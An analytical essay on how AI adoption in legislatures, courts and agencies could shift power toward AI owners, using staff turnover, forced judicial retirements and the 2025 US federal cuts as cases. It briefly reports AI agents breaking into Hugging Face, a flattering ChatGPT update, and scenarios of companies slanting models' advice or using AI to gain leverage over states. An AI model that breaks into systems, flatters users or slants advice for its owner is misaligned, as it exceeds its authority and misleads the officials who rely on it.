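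Judges' staff also use AI, sometimes without the judge's knowledge. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, told the Senate that AI had contributed to orders they had withdrawn because of serious errors. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, and a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft Wingate's order. Two cases are too few to show how common the practice is, and courts have an incentive not to disclose it.

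The British government gave Copilot to 20,000 officials for three months in late 2024. The officials estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, mostly on routine work such as drafting documents and summarising meetings. People are not very good at judging how much time a tool saves them, but the trial shows how quickly one supplier's product can reach a large number of civil servants.

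### Drafting help and delegated judgement

A legislator who has decided what to say and asks a chatbot to put it into words is getting drafting help. If the legislator accepts the system's choice between options without weighing the alternatives, that is delegated judgement. Most of the uses journalists have found in Congress are drafting help or simple research. Angus King, an 82-year-old senator from Maine, asked Claude for figures on wind and solar power during a hearing in April 2026. In *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Larreal, 2026), King said that Claude was very useful for data but that its analysis needed more care.

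Some uses fall between the two. One House subcommittee asked AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. The members still ran the hearing, but the system influenced whom they heard and what they asked. A summary of a long report can influence readers similarly, since those who have only the summary cannot tell what it left out.

Current rules try to keep the final decision with a person. The House forbids staff from letting AI finalise legislation or make personnel decisions. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* adds that a manager must approve its use for letters to constituents or a member's talking points. But most staff who spoke to the Washington Post did not know the rules, and nobody interviewed could name a case of enforcement. Rules elsewhere can be even looser, and Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI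 to write laws. What could go wrong?* says that no regulation requires a human to draft the text of a law.

At least one government has announced that it would go further. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over decisions on public tenders to protect them from bribery. If Diella chose the winners, the government would be delegating judgement about who receives public money.

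These rules keep a human in charge of the final decision, but that may limit AI's influence less than expected. Supreme Court clerks cast no votes and know far less law than the justices, yet they seem to have had the most influence in the cases that justices had most reason to decide for themselves. A chatbot that argued well could likewise affect important decisions, even if every office obeyed the rules.

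### One model advising many offices

Hundreds of employers each choose their own human advisers and replace them a few at a time. An AI model can advise all those employers at once, and its supplier can change it for all of them on the same day. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days after complaints. Copilot is designed to refuse to criticise politicians or parties, and this restriction applies to every House office that uses it, although criticising the other party is a normal part of an aide's job.

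Suppose a legislature has 400 offices with ten advisers each. Kao and Ji found that the average House aide stays in Congress for just over two years, so roughly half of the 4,000 advisers would leave each year, or eight on an ordinary working day. If support for a policy is 10 points higher among the newcomers than among those who leave, the formula for cohort replacement gives a change of

r(E − X) = 0.5 × 10 = 5 points a year

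in the advisers' average view. Now suppose that one AI model supplies half of all the advice, and an update makes it 10 points more favourable to the policy. The average advice moves by 0.5 × 10 = 5 points as soon as the update is released. Among career federal officials, who leave at 6.2 per cent a year, replacement would take much longer to have the same effect:

| Source of advice | Change in average advice | Time for a 5-point change |
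|---|---|---|
| Career federal officials | 0.62 points a year | 8 years |
| Congressional staff | 5 points a year | 1 year |
| AI model that supplies half of the advice | 5 points per update | 1 day |

Congressional staff already turn over quickly, so speed alone may matter less there than the loss of variety. When 400 offices each choose their own advisers, one office's mistakes may offset another's. Let s be the typical size of the error in an office's advice, measured as a standard deviation. If the errors of N offices are independent, the typical error in their average is

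s/√N.

If 400 offices make independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average is 20/√400 = 1 point. If every office instead relies on one model with an error of 20 points, the errors don't cancel and the average is also wrong by 20 points.

Real staff are less independent than this. In Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues' survey, nine in ten aides erred in the same direction about background checks, so averaging their answers would not have removed the error. A model much more accurate than a typical aide might therefore be the better adviser, even if 400 offices all relied on it. But its errors would be harder to notice, because no office would have different advice to compare with its own.

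A shared AI model would also link members of opposite parties, which human staff rarely do. Fewer than 50 of the 12,938 senior and policy aides in Montgomery and Nyhan's records had worked for members of both parties. New ideas that staff carry from one office to another therefore stay mostly within one party, while an update to a popular chatbot would reach both at once.

The same reasoning applies to a court. Suppose all nine justices of the US Supreme Court took advice from one model, which had as much influence as their clerks have had. Suppose also that an update made the model more conservative, by as much as the gap between a typical justice's most liberal and most conservative clerks. In legally significant cases, conservative votes would rise by 22 per cent. If each justice would otherwise have voted conservatively 44 per cent of the time, that adds nearly 10 points per justice,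 or 0.9 votes per case across the court. When human clerks change, some justices get more liberal clerks and others get more conservative ones, so the effects partly cancel. An update to a shared model would push all nine justices in the same direction, and a shift of almost one vote could decide many cases that now end five to four.

This calculation assumes that justices would trust a model as much as a clerk who works beside them for a year, but they might trust it more or less. Justices can also protect themselves from one-sided advice. Antonin Scalia, for example, often hired liberal clerks on purpose. A justice could ask a chatbot to argue the opposite case, but both arguments would come from a model trained by the same company.

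AI owners could find it easier to gain influence by controlling a widely used model than by lobbying. A company that wants a weaker AI bill now has to persuade many aides in many offices, and new aides keep arriving. If most of those offices used the company's model to summarise the bill, the company could try to influence them all with one change to the model. Staff turnover would then do less to slow a shift of power towards AI owners, even though the legislators themselves had not been replaced. No supplier is known to have tried this on a legislature.

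### Limits on the supplier's influence

Offices that distrust a model can use another. House staff have four approved chatbots to choose from, and a trainer of congressional staff interviewed by AEI says that each approved model responds a little differently. If four suppliers shared the market equally and their errors were independent, the 20-point error in the example would fall to 20/√4 = 10 points. Different companies' models learn from much of the same text, however, so their errors probably overlap. If c is the correlation between any two models' errors and k is the number of suppliers, the typical error in the average is

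s√(c + (1 − c)/k).

With c at 0.5 and four suppliers, this comes to about 16 points. A hundred suppliers would reduce it only to 14. Competition protects better against a company that deliberately changes its own model than against mistakes that all models share.

Changing supplier also takes time and some willingness to learn a new product. House officials chose Copilot partly because the chamber already ran on Microsoft software. An office would have no reason to switch until it noticed a change in the advice, and it could easily miss a small change in how a chatbot summarised AI bills.

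An office that runs a downloadable model on its own computers gets firmer protection, because the developer cannot alter that copy and the advice stays the same until the office replaces it. The office still depends on the choices the developer made in training, and an old copy will fall behind newer models. Some legislators have also begun to commission their own tools. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the Republican Study Committee, a group of House conservatives, developed a "Byrd Bot" to help write a budget plan that complies with the Senate's rules. Such a tool gives the group control over its instructions and documents, but not necessarily over the underlying model.

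Officials can also reject the advice, as the House's lawyers do when they rewrite a chatbot's draft. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan forbids her staff to use AI for final products such as speeches, and holds unannounced inspections. This protection depends on people who know enough to spot a mistake and have time to look for one. The House's lawyers are short of time, and more than half of them have less than ten years' experience. A wrong citation is much easier to spot than a summary that gives one side's arguments slightly more space.

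Developers also do not fully control what values their models acquire. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make older versions of Claude behave better. Training a model on cases that resembled a particular test improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate checks. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test almost to zero, though the dilemmas were quite different from the situations in the test. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

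A company that tried to make its model favour AI owners in all policy advice might therefore fail, or produce a model that behaved oddly enough to attract attention. But a narrow change could be enough, because a model that gave slanted advice only on AI regulation, and balanced advice on subjects like farming and pensions, would still serve the company's main interest. The company could also leave the model's values alone and add an instruction or a filter, as Microsoft did with political requests to Copilot.

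Poor control also means that a model can have political leanings nobody chose. Decker used Claude to rate the politics of congressional texts and found that AI-written ones were more socially progressive in both parties, by about 30 per cent of the gap between the parties. The difference appeared in tributes and resolutions but not in bills that would change the law. Decker suspects that it reflects the chatbots' style and the kinds of text members use them for. Because an AI model also did the rating, this is weak evidence about AI's politics. The lack of a visible effect on substantive bills is more relevant, and suggests that legislators have so far kept control of policy.

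Slanted advice might also fail to persuade, as it did with most voters in Velez and colleagues' experiment. But those voters seldom raised the subject in question, whereas an aide working on an AI bill might ask about it every day.

### Fewer junior posts and the path to office

In a legislature, chatbots are often best at the work that beginners do. In a House office, the most junior policy staff are legislative correspondents, who answer constituents' letters and help with research. Those who do well become legislative assistants, then directors, and promotion often comes within a year or two. If offices stopped hiring correspondents, fewer people would learn how to draft a bill or judge someone else's draft. Eventually, there would also be fewer experienced staff able to correct AI's mistakes.

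Junior posts are also a route to elected office. Congressional Research Service profiles of recent Congresses suggest that roughly one member in six once worked as congressional staff. Mitch McConnell was an aide to a Kentucky senator in the late 1960s, well before winning his own Senate seat. Micah Lasher worked for Jerry Nadler before winning the primary to succeed him.

The link is much stronger at the top of the judiciary. A-Mark Foundation's *How Much Influence Do Supreme Court Law Clerks Wield?* (2022) counts ten former Supreme Court clerks who became justices there. Six of them are among the nine current justices. Clerkships lead to other influential work too. Empirical SCOTUS's *The Ultimate Guide to Supreme Court Clerk Pipelines* (2025) describes the later work of three clerks from the court's 2002 term. One argued the case that ended affirmative action in college admissions, another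 designed a Texas abortion law, and the third litigated whether Donald Trump could appear on the 2024 ballot. Law firms now offer departing clerks signing bonuses of nearly half a million dollars.

The best-known evidence that AI reduces entry-level hiring comes from private companies. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations in which AI could do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, with ones less exposed to it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed after late 2022, even allowing for firm-wide changes. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, and did not appear where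 they used it to assist their own work.

Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same firm removes some of these influences, but a firm short of money may cut trainees first for reasons unrelated to AI.

Public offices may also react differently from companies. A representative has a fixed budget, may employ up to 18 full-time staff, and makes no profit by employing fewer. One 22-year-old press secretary told the Washington Post that AI saved her three or four hours a week. If everyone in an office of 18 saved as much, the total would be about one and a half full-time jobs. The representative could cut those jobs or ask for more speeches and letters. So far the House has needed more legislative lawyers, employing 59 per cent more in 2025 than in the Congress elected in 2018. Federal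 hiring halved in 2025 after a political decision to shrink the workforce, so the drop is poor evidence of how AI affects junior posts.

AI could make politics easier to enter. Members of South Dakota's senate have no full-time staff, and one member, Amber Hulse, uses AI to do research, write speeches and letters, and draft laws. A newcomer with no experience of government could now get help that was once available only to well-funded members. Knowing how to use a chatbot might make the contacts that aides build over several years less necessary, though it would not replace them.

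Losing junior posts would change who was ready to become a legislator or judge, though it would not by itself slow turnover, because seats would fall vacant as often as before. People who could no longer rise through a staff job might need their own money, an existing reputation or a rich backer, and AI owners already finance candidates for open seats. Kao and Ji's results suggest that some moderation would be lost too, since human staff have tempered the bills of the more extreme offices.

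These effects would take a long time to reach the highest posts. The six current justices who once clerked at the Supreme Court joined it between 21 and 24 years after their clerkships ended. If clerkships disappeared in 2030, presidents could still choose among former clerks for two decades or more. In a five-year AI transition, the loss of junior posts would hardly change who held high office. After thirty years, though, few candidates for the Supreme Court might ever have worked in a judge's chambers.

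## Removing officials all at once

A government that does not want to wait for judges and officials to leave can sometimes force many of them out at once, for example by lowering their retirement age or dismissing everyone who belonged to a banned party. Years of turnover then happen within months. But the government still needs people to do the work, which has often limited how many it could remove.

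### New retirement ages for judges

Constitutions commonly stop a government from dismissing a judge but let parliament set the age at which all judges retire. Suppose that judges join a court at age a and serve until retirement age R, with their ages evenly spread in between. If parliament suddenly lowers the limit to R′, the share who must leave is

(R − R′)/(R − a).

If a court's judges join at 50 and retire at 70, lowering the retirement age to 65 removes a quarter of them at once. Those vacancies would otherwise have arisen over five years, and a different government might have filled some of them.

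Until the end of 2011, Hungarian judges could serve to the age of 70. Viktor Orbán's government, which had a two-thirds majority in parliament, then lowered the limit to 62. This removed about 200 judges within a year, or 10 per cent of the total, according to EUbusiness' *EU court blasts Hungary over forced retirement of judges*. The European Commission (2013) puts the figure at around 274, including prosecutors. Tünde Handó, the official with new powers over judicial appointments, was married to a prominent politician from the governing party.

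The government said it wanted a common retirement age across the public service and a better balance of ages in the courts. In November 2012 the EU's highest court ruled that the law was unjustified age discrimination (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges*, 2012). Hungary had not explained why it could not phase the change in, according to agediscrimination.info's *Commission v Hungary*. The court also expected young lawyers to fill the vacancies, which would create a new age imbalance.

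Hungary then adopted an age limit of 65, phased in over ten years, and offered the removed judges their jobs back with compensation. But judges who had led a court could not reclaim that position if somebody else now held it, so the government kept some of its new court leaders despite losing the case.

A Polish law of April 2018 lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, including for those already serving. It covered 27 of 72 judges, among them the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, who refused to accept her retirement and kept coming to work. Judges over 65 could ask the country's president for permission to stay. eucrim's *CJEU* explains that the EU court objected to his unlimited discretion over these requests and doubted the government's stated aims.

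This time the EU court acted before the government could settle replacements into the posts. In October 2018 it ordered Poland to suspend the law, and Poland dropped the changes that December, six months before the final judgment (Kosc, 2019, *Poland’s Supreme Court reform breaches EU law, the bloc’s top court rules*). The removed judges returned, but the government had also created two new chambers at the Supreme Court, and the judges it had appointed to them kept their posts.

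El Salvador's law went further, and nobody reversed it. In May 2021 the Legislative Assembly, which President Nayib Bukele's party controlled, replaced the Supreme Court judges who heard constitutional cases. On 31 August the Assembly passed the law, which required judges to retire at 60 or after 30 years' service. Judges had previously had no compulsory retirement age. The law exempted the Supreme Court, whose new majority would choose replacements for the retired judges (Human Rights Watch, *El Salvador*, 2021).

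The rule covered a third of the country's 690 judges, according to The Rio Times' *New El Salvador law orders compulsory retirement*. Fewer seem to have left, because the Supreme Court could let judges stay on. Voz Pública's *Supreme Court prepares to dismiss employees over 60* (2024) says over a hundred judicial officials had to retire. One of those dismissed was Jorge Guzmán, who was in charge of the case about the 1981 El Mozote massacre, in which at least 1,000 civilians died.

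*Muzzled Justice* (2024), by DPLF, a legal foundation that studies Latin American courts, describes how the government made the change easier to carry out. Judges who resigned before the law took effect received a bonus, and the Supreme Court's president told El Faro that he had given each judge between $80,000 and $90,000. The court appointed replacements without the normal entry procedure and used transfers to reward or punish judges who stayed.

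The Assembly's president, Ernesto Castro, defended the law as a way to get rid of corrupt judges. But the age limit did not bind people the government favoured. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed other officials to make room for two former members of the electoral tribunal that had allowed Bukele to run for re-election. They were 60 and 68, too old to be judges under the 2021 law, according to El Salvador Now's *Supreme Court removes judges to install former TSE officials* (2024).

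### Removing Nazis from German courts

No government in these countries had to replace more than a few hundred judges, and each had plenty of lawyers to choose from. The Allies who occupied Germany in 1945 had a much harder task. By mid-1946 the American authorities had removed or barred more than 300,000 people in their zone from public office and responsible jobs in business. The courts were especially difficult to staff because, by British estimates, about nine in ten German lawyers had belonged to the Nazi party.

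In the British zone, officials soon gave up trying to run courts without former Nazis. They adopted a "piggyback" rule, which allowed a court to appoint one former party member for every judge with a clean record, and dropped this limit in 1946. In 1951 a West German law gave most of the dismissed civil servants the right to return to public service.

The Soviet authorities, by contrast, dismissed most of the judges in their zone and trained "people's judges" in courses that at first lasted only about six months. These recruits knew little law, but they owed their careers to the new regime. Over the following decades, East Germany had far fewer former Nazis on the bench than West Germany, and its courts served the ruling party.

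### The replacement constraint

A ruler can dismiss only as many people as others can replace, and the replacements must be both competent and loyal. The exception is work that the ruler can do without. Let D be the number of people dismissed, R the number of competent and loyal replacements available, and W the number of posts that can stay empty, either because colleagues can absorb the work or because the ruler does not mind if it stops. Then

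D ≤ R + W.

In Hungary, R was probably well above 200, so the constraint had little effect. In the British zone R was tiny, and W was small because an occupied country still needed courts. The Soviet authorities raised R by accepting less competent judges.

AI systems that could do official work would add a third term, A, the number of posts whose work they could take over:

D ≤ R + W + A.

In a hypothetical ministry of 1,000 officials, the ruler has 50 suitable replacements and can leave 100 posts empty. The ruler can therefore dismiss 150 people but must keep 850, many of whom may object to what they are told to do. If AI can take over 600 more posts, the ruler can dismiss 750 people and keep only the 250 most obedient officials.

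The AI systems would also have to obey the ruler, and their supplier might have more control over that than the ruler. A company could restrict what its model did for the ministry or withdraw it. A ruler who replaced officials with AI would therefore depend less on the officials and more on the AI's owners, unless the government ran its own models.

The law would still require a person for some tasks. Often a particular office-holder must sign a decision, but that may protect only a few jobs, since one official can sign thousands of decisions that an AI system has prepared. Judges are better protected, because in most countries only a properly appointed judge can decide a case, but a court could manage with fewer of them if AI did their research and drafting. A governing party with a large enough majority can also change such laws, as El Salvador's did.

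Other limits are practical. Soldiers and police officers take orders from human commanders, and people must carry out arrests and deportations until machines can. Inspectors have to visit slaughterhouses and nuclear sites. MeriTalk (2026) reported that between March and August 2025, while the US government was paying staff to resign, its Agriculture Department advertised for consumer safety inspectors in 54 cities where an employee later left under that offer.

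### The US federal cuts of 2025 and 2026

The American cuts are the best available test of whether AI already loosens the constraint. President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and froze most hiring. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) pushed agencies to cut staff. Elon Musk, who also owned the AI company xAI, led DOGE for its first four months.

GAO counted about 378,000 departures from 22 large agencies in 2025. Pew Research Center's count for the whole federal workforce was lower, at 348,219, because it leaves out some transfers between government jobs. Of the departures GAO counted, 83 per cent were retirements or resignations and less than 2 per cent were formal layoffs. Those who left included about 129,000 people who accepted "deferred resignation", an offer of several months' paid leave in return for agreeing to go.

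Many of these people might have stayed if their jobs had seemed safe. Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes?* (2025) quotes an interview with a former Social Security employee who thought it was better to leave voluntarily than to be forced out.

The losses varied widely between agencies:

| Agency | Left | Hired | Net change in staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 70.4% | 7.2% | −45.6% |
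| Treasury | 30.6% | 3.9% | −26.1% |
| Social Security | 15.1% | 0.2% | −13.7% |
| Veterans Affairs | 12.1% | 6.2% | −7.3% |
| Homeland Security | 12.1% | 11.2% | −0.9% |

The first two columns are shares of each agency's average workforce during 2025, and the last compares January 2026 with December 2024. Homeland Security hardly shrank, because the administration hired people to increase deportations, its top priority. The department's Immigration and Customs Enforcement agency grew by 36 per cent, to 28,272 people.

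The cuts were not aimed at long-serving officials. The share of employees under 35 fell from 18 to 16.8 per cent, and the share with less than two years' service, who were the easiest to fire, fell the most.

#### What AI took over

The 22 agencies hired about 127,000 people but did not replace roughly 251,000 of those who left. If AI had taken over those jobs, services should have carried on much as before.

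This happened in part at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, which shrank from about 102,000 workers to 74,000. AP's *IRS did better than expected after slashing staff, except on the phone* (2026) reports that the agency sent out refunds in 2026 more smoothly than expected. But computers had handled most simple returns for many years. The agency's chatbots and voice bots had already held 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, before most of the cuts, according to The Washington Times (2026).

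Taxpayers who needed help from a person fared badly. On the busiest phone line, the average wait reached 45 minutes and a human answered only 31 per cent of calls, according to Partnership for Public Service figures reported by MeriTalk. The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, called the filing season the best the IRS had ever had. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s IRS cuts undermined filing season performance* (2026) disputes this, citing backlogs in processing returns and the shortage of help by phone.

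The cuts also removed people who could have put AI to use. The IRS had 126 uses of AI in its inventory in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also urged the agency to fill gaps in its staff's skills. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* argues that DOGE may have made it harder for federal agencies to adopt AI. About 20,000 technology workers left the government in 2025, and a programme to recruit 1,000 new ones had hired 125 by mid-2026.

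The most promising case is the Department of Veterans Affairs. An automated system helped cut the average time to process a claim from 141 days to 81, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). The department lost 7 per cent of its staff in 2025, so it processed claims faster with fewer people overall. It is not clear how much of the improvement came from the system, but deciding claims from written records is the kind of work that AI should be able to take over early.

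AI did not replace most of the people who left. The government dropped some of their work, as when it dismantled its foreign aid agency, USAID, whose staff fell from 4,895 to 258. Elsewhere the work slowed down or passed to colleagues. The Social Security Administration moved about 2,000 employees to field offices, phone lines and claims, and later asked staff from its risk and quality department to volunteer to answer calls for 120 days. In the constraint, W was large and A was small.

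The AI systems of 2025 were also much weaker than those available by late 2026. The same cuts might do less damage if a government made them again, provided it kept enough people to install and check the systems.

#### Who came back

Agencies reversed some dismissals almost immediately. In February 2025 the Department of Energy fired 350 people who looked after the country's nuclear weapons, then tried to reinstate them all within a day. Brookings counted 25,747 such reversals by late 2025. Courts appear to have ordered about half of them, and agencies made about a quarter without a court ruling or before one. The count relies on news reports and press releases because the government keeps no official tally.

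Courts and Congress also stopped some layoffs. The administration announced more than 4,000 during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. A federal judge paused them, and the law that ended the shutdown cancelled the notices. *Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the administration withdrew the policy behind the layoffs in a September 2026 settlement with unions.

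By mid-2026 many agencies were hiring again. NOTUS's *DOGE Is Officially Ending. Agencies Are Hiring Again* (2026) reports that the IRS had special authority to recruit 8,000 people quickly. The health department, which had laid off 10,000, wanted 12,000 new staff. But most agencies had replaced only a small share of their losses, and the office that runs the Agriculture Department's nutrition programmes had replaced 0.3 per cent.

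How far the government undid its own cuts is disputed. The Partnership for Public Service matched 20,557 people who took deferred resignation with someone later hired into the same kind of job in the same part of an agency. The replacements in comparable posts started 1.4 pay grades lower on average, and 63 per cent had never worked for the federal government. Agencies hired 8,642 of the replacements before the employees they were matched with had left.

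The government's personnel office, OPM, replied in *Last Year’s Workforce Reductions Were Real* (2026) that this was only 14.7 per cent of the 139,928 people in the programme, and that broad job categories exaggerate the number of true replacements. OPM is right that most of the reduction has lasted. However, when a post stays unfilled, the matching cannot show whether the work was unnecessary or is needed but not being done.

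### The argument for elected control

Supporters argue that mass removals give voters more control over government, because officials whom the president cannot remove may obstruct the policies people voted for, sometimes for years. The procurement research by Spenkuch and colleagues partly supports this argument. It found that elections hardly change the party balance among career staff and that officials work slightly less well under a president from the other party. Some conservatives go further, arguing that the US Constitution puts the president in charge of the whole executive branch. Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding?* suggests that the first firings were meant to test this "unitary executive" theory in court.

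OPM also defends the cuts as a chance to bring in people with new skills and to hire in line with the administration's priorities. Denazification shows that a complete change of officials can be justified. Few people would argue that the Allies should have left every Nazi judge in place until retirement.

Opponents reply that voters also elect Congress, which created the agencies and pays for them. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* points out that Congress never authorised the deferred resignation programme. The method also fitted the argument poorly. The programme was open to most employees, so it did not single out those who obstruct the president, and employees in their first year on probation have not had time to become entrenched.

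Some cuts worked against the president's own promises. Trump had campaigned on the price of eggs, which avian flu had pushed up. The Agriculture Department then told 58 facilities dealing with the disease that they would lose a quarter of their staff, but backed down after Republicans in Congress complained.

A newer policy suits the argument better. An executive order created Schedule Policy/Career, a category for officials who help make policy, and removed most of their protection against dismissal. OPM initially expected it to cover about 50,000 posts, according to American University's *Safeguarding US Federal Workforce* (2026). It targets the officials most able to frustrate a president. But the next president could use the same power, so policy staff might change with each government, and limits on AI owners could disappear as quickly as they arrived.

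The argument is weakest for judges, whose job includes ruling against an elected government when it breaks the law. If a government can choose which judges stay past the age limit, as Poland's president could, all of them have a reason to please it.

In 2025, angry constituents and worried legislators responded to the failures by forcing agencies to rehire. If AI could answer the phones and process claims, fewer people would notice that the officials had gone, and this pressure on the government would weaken. A later government that wanted human officials back would also face the replacement constraint. The experienced staff would have retired or found other work, and the government would have to train their successors while relying on AI owners to keep services running.

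## How power can shift while the same people stay in office

Existing law lets AI companies sell their systems to banks, hospitals and ministries, so their power could grow for years while every legislator and judge stayed in place. This is the most serious objection to the idea that generational turnover slows political change. Research on American social policy describes how something similar has happened before.

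### Drift

A rule can stop working as intended because the world changes and nobody updates the rule. Political scientists call this drift. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, give the minimum wage as an example. If a law sets the wage at a fixed sum and prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the wage loses about 45 per cent of its buying power in 20 years, although no legislator votes to cut it.

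In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) accepted that most American welfare programmes had kept their rules, but argued that drift had left them protecting people against a shrinking share of the risks they faced. His argument challenged a common view of the American welfare state. Research in the 1990s, led by the political scientist Paul Pierson, had found that welfare states survived most attempts to cut them, because cuts hurt particular groups, who fight back, while each taxpayer gains little.

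Health insurance shows how this happened. The United States relies heavily on employers to provide benefits, and private benefits that the government subsidised and regulated made up more than a third of its social spending in 1995, after adjusting for taxes. As medical costs rose, fewer lower-paid workers had insurance through their jobs, and families bore more of the risk themselves. In the early 1990s reformers tried to fill the gap with wider public coverage, but conservatives and the affected industries defeated them. The defeat allowed private coverage to go on shrinking, and opponents of a larger government role got much of what they wanted without passing a law. Researchers who looked only for changes in the law would have counted the defeat as a "nonevent", in Hacker's word.

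Hacker does not assume that every such gap is deliberate. Legislators may fail to update a rule because they are busy or cannot agree on a replacement. In *Reassessing Policy Drift*, Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) warn that inaction is hard to see, so claims of policy drift need strong evidence.

People who benefit from drift have an advantage, because blocking an update is usually easier than passing one. Suppose a law needs the agreement of the House, the Senate, the president and the Supreme Court, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that all four agree is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. Opponents need only one of them to refuse. Blocking an update also attracts less attention than repealing a popular law. According to Galvin and Hacker, voters rarely lead campaigns to update a rule, because they would first have to notice that nothing had happened and then work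 out what an update would have changed.

Drift can eventually provoke a response, though. Galvin and Hacker studied labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, and found that in each case drift put pressure on the groups that had supported the original policy and encouraged new groups to form. These groups often turned to places their opponents did not control, such as state governments. Only health care and welfare ended in major federal legislation. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010, about 16 years after the previous attempt at health reform collapsed.

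### Gains that need no new law

AI owners could gain power in much the same way. When an employer buys an AI system instead of hiring people, income moves from workers to the system's suppliers without any official's approval. A ministry that buys the same system needs an official to sign the contract, but existing rules usually allow this. Once the ministry's experienced staff have left and its procedures depend on the system, the supplier has more influence than it had as a bidder. Governments can also adopt AI quickly. On 29 September 2026, President Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

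In these cases, slow turnover delays the public's response while the shift continues. Suppose AI owners' share of national income rises by 2 percentage points a year. Voters want to tax these gains, but the current House refuses. If it takes four years to elect a new majority, the share will have risen by 8 points before the tax passes. If the Supreme Court then strikes down the tax, and supporters of the tax have to wait another 15 years for a new majority of justices, the total rise will be 38 points. By then, AI owners would have far more money to spend on opposing the tax.

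If a legislature takes several years to agree on a rule, the rule may no longer fit the technology. In September 2026 the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, and that consensus remained elusive (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

Market power could also turn into political power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) describes a scenario in which a few companies supply much of the world's cognitive labour. They buy up firms in industries such as energy and logistics, and merge with the security state. They can then punish a country or a disfavoured firm by cutting off systems the target cannot do without, much as a general strike would. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.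 It depends on whether competitors can catch up cheaply with the leading models.

Even this scenario depends partly on people in office. It begins when governments, which want growth and worry about foreign rivals, give AI companies lighter rules than everyone else. Legislators could slow the process by refusing, and competition authorities could block some of the takeovers. The brake therefore still works on the parts of the shift that require a new exemption, a merger approval or a permit for a power line.

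Old rules can also restrict AI owners more as the world changes. A planning procedure that hardly mattered when data centres were small becomes a serious obstacle when they need as much electricity as a city. Courts can also apply existing laws to new situations. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped bring a class action under a California law on computer access and fraud. The plaintiffs argue that the company cannot escape liability because the agents acted autonomously. If the court agrees, it will have changed the law's effect without any legislator or judge being replaced. As Galvin and Hacker would expect, state legislatures have also acted where Congress has not, mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions.

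### When the state needs its citizens less

Elections could continue on schedule but have less influence on what governments do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments respond to citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police officers, and staff the offices and courts that apply the law. If AI systems took over these roles, a government would lose less by ignoring its voters.

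A hypothetical tax system shows how this could happen without a new law. Suppose that wages make up 60 per cent of national income, roughly the long-run American share, and that the government taxes them at 30 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent goes to owners of capital, who pay 15 per cent. Revenue is then

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 15 = 24 per cent of national income,

and three-quarters of it comes from wages. If AI reduces the wage share to 20 per cent, revenue falls to 18 per cent of national income, and wages supply only a third of it. The government would collect as much money as before if the economy had grown by a third, but it would now depend mainly on profits, many of them earned by AI owners.

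Good historical evidence shows that states have depended on citizens for money, labour and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite research, including work by the historian Charles Tilly, that links this dependence to the growth of political rights. The link is plausible, but rights also spread for other reasons, including the example of neighbouring countries. The claim that AI will replace enough human work to end the dependence is a forecast.

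The claim that governments would then respond less to citizens rests mainly on an analogy with "rentier states", which depend on revenue from oil or other outside sources. These states don't need to tax broadly, and they use their wealth to keep the army and powerful families loyal. But many were already autocracies when they found oil. Norway, which was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions may survive a change in the source of government revenue, although Norway still taxes its workers heavily and needs them to run the state. No country has had a government that could do without most of its people, so rentier states can't tell us whether such a government would respond less to its citizens.

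Slightly more direct evidence supports the prediction that politicians will rely on AI systems to work out what to propose and what the law means. Congressional staff already use chatbots, though elected members seem to have kept control of policy so far.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, voters could keep replacing legislators at the usual rate but achieve less each time. A newly elected majority might pass a law but depend on AI owners' systems to enforce it or their taxes to fund it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this loss of influence could become permanent, but even a temporary loss would weaken the main way turnover reverses political decisions.

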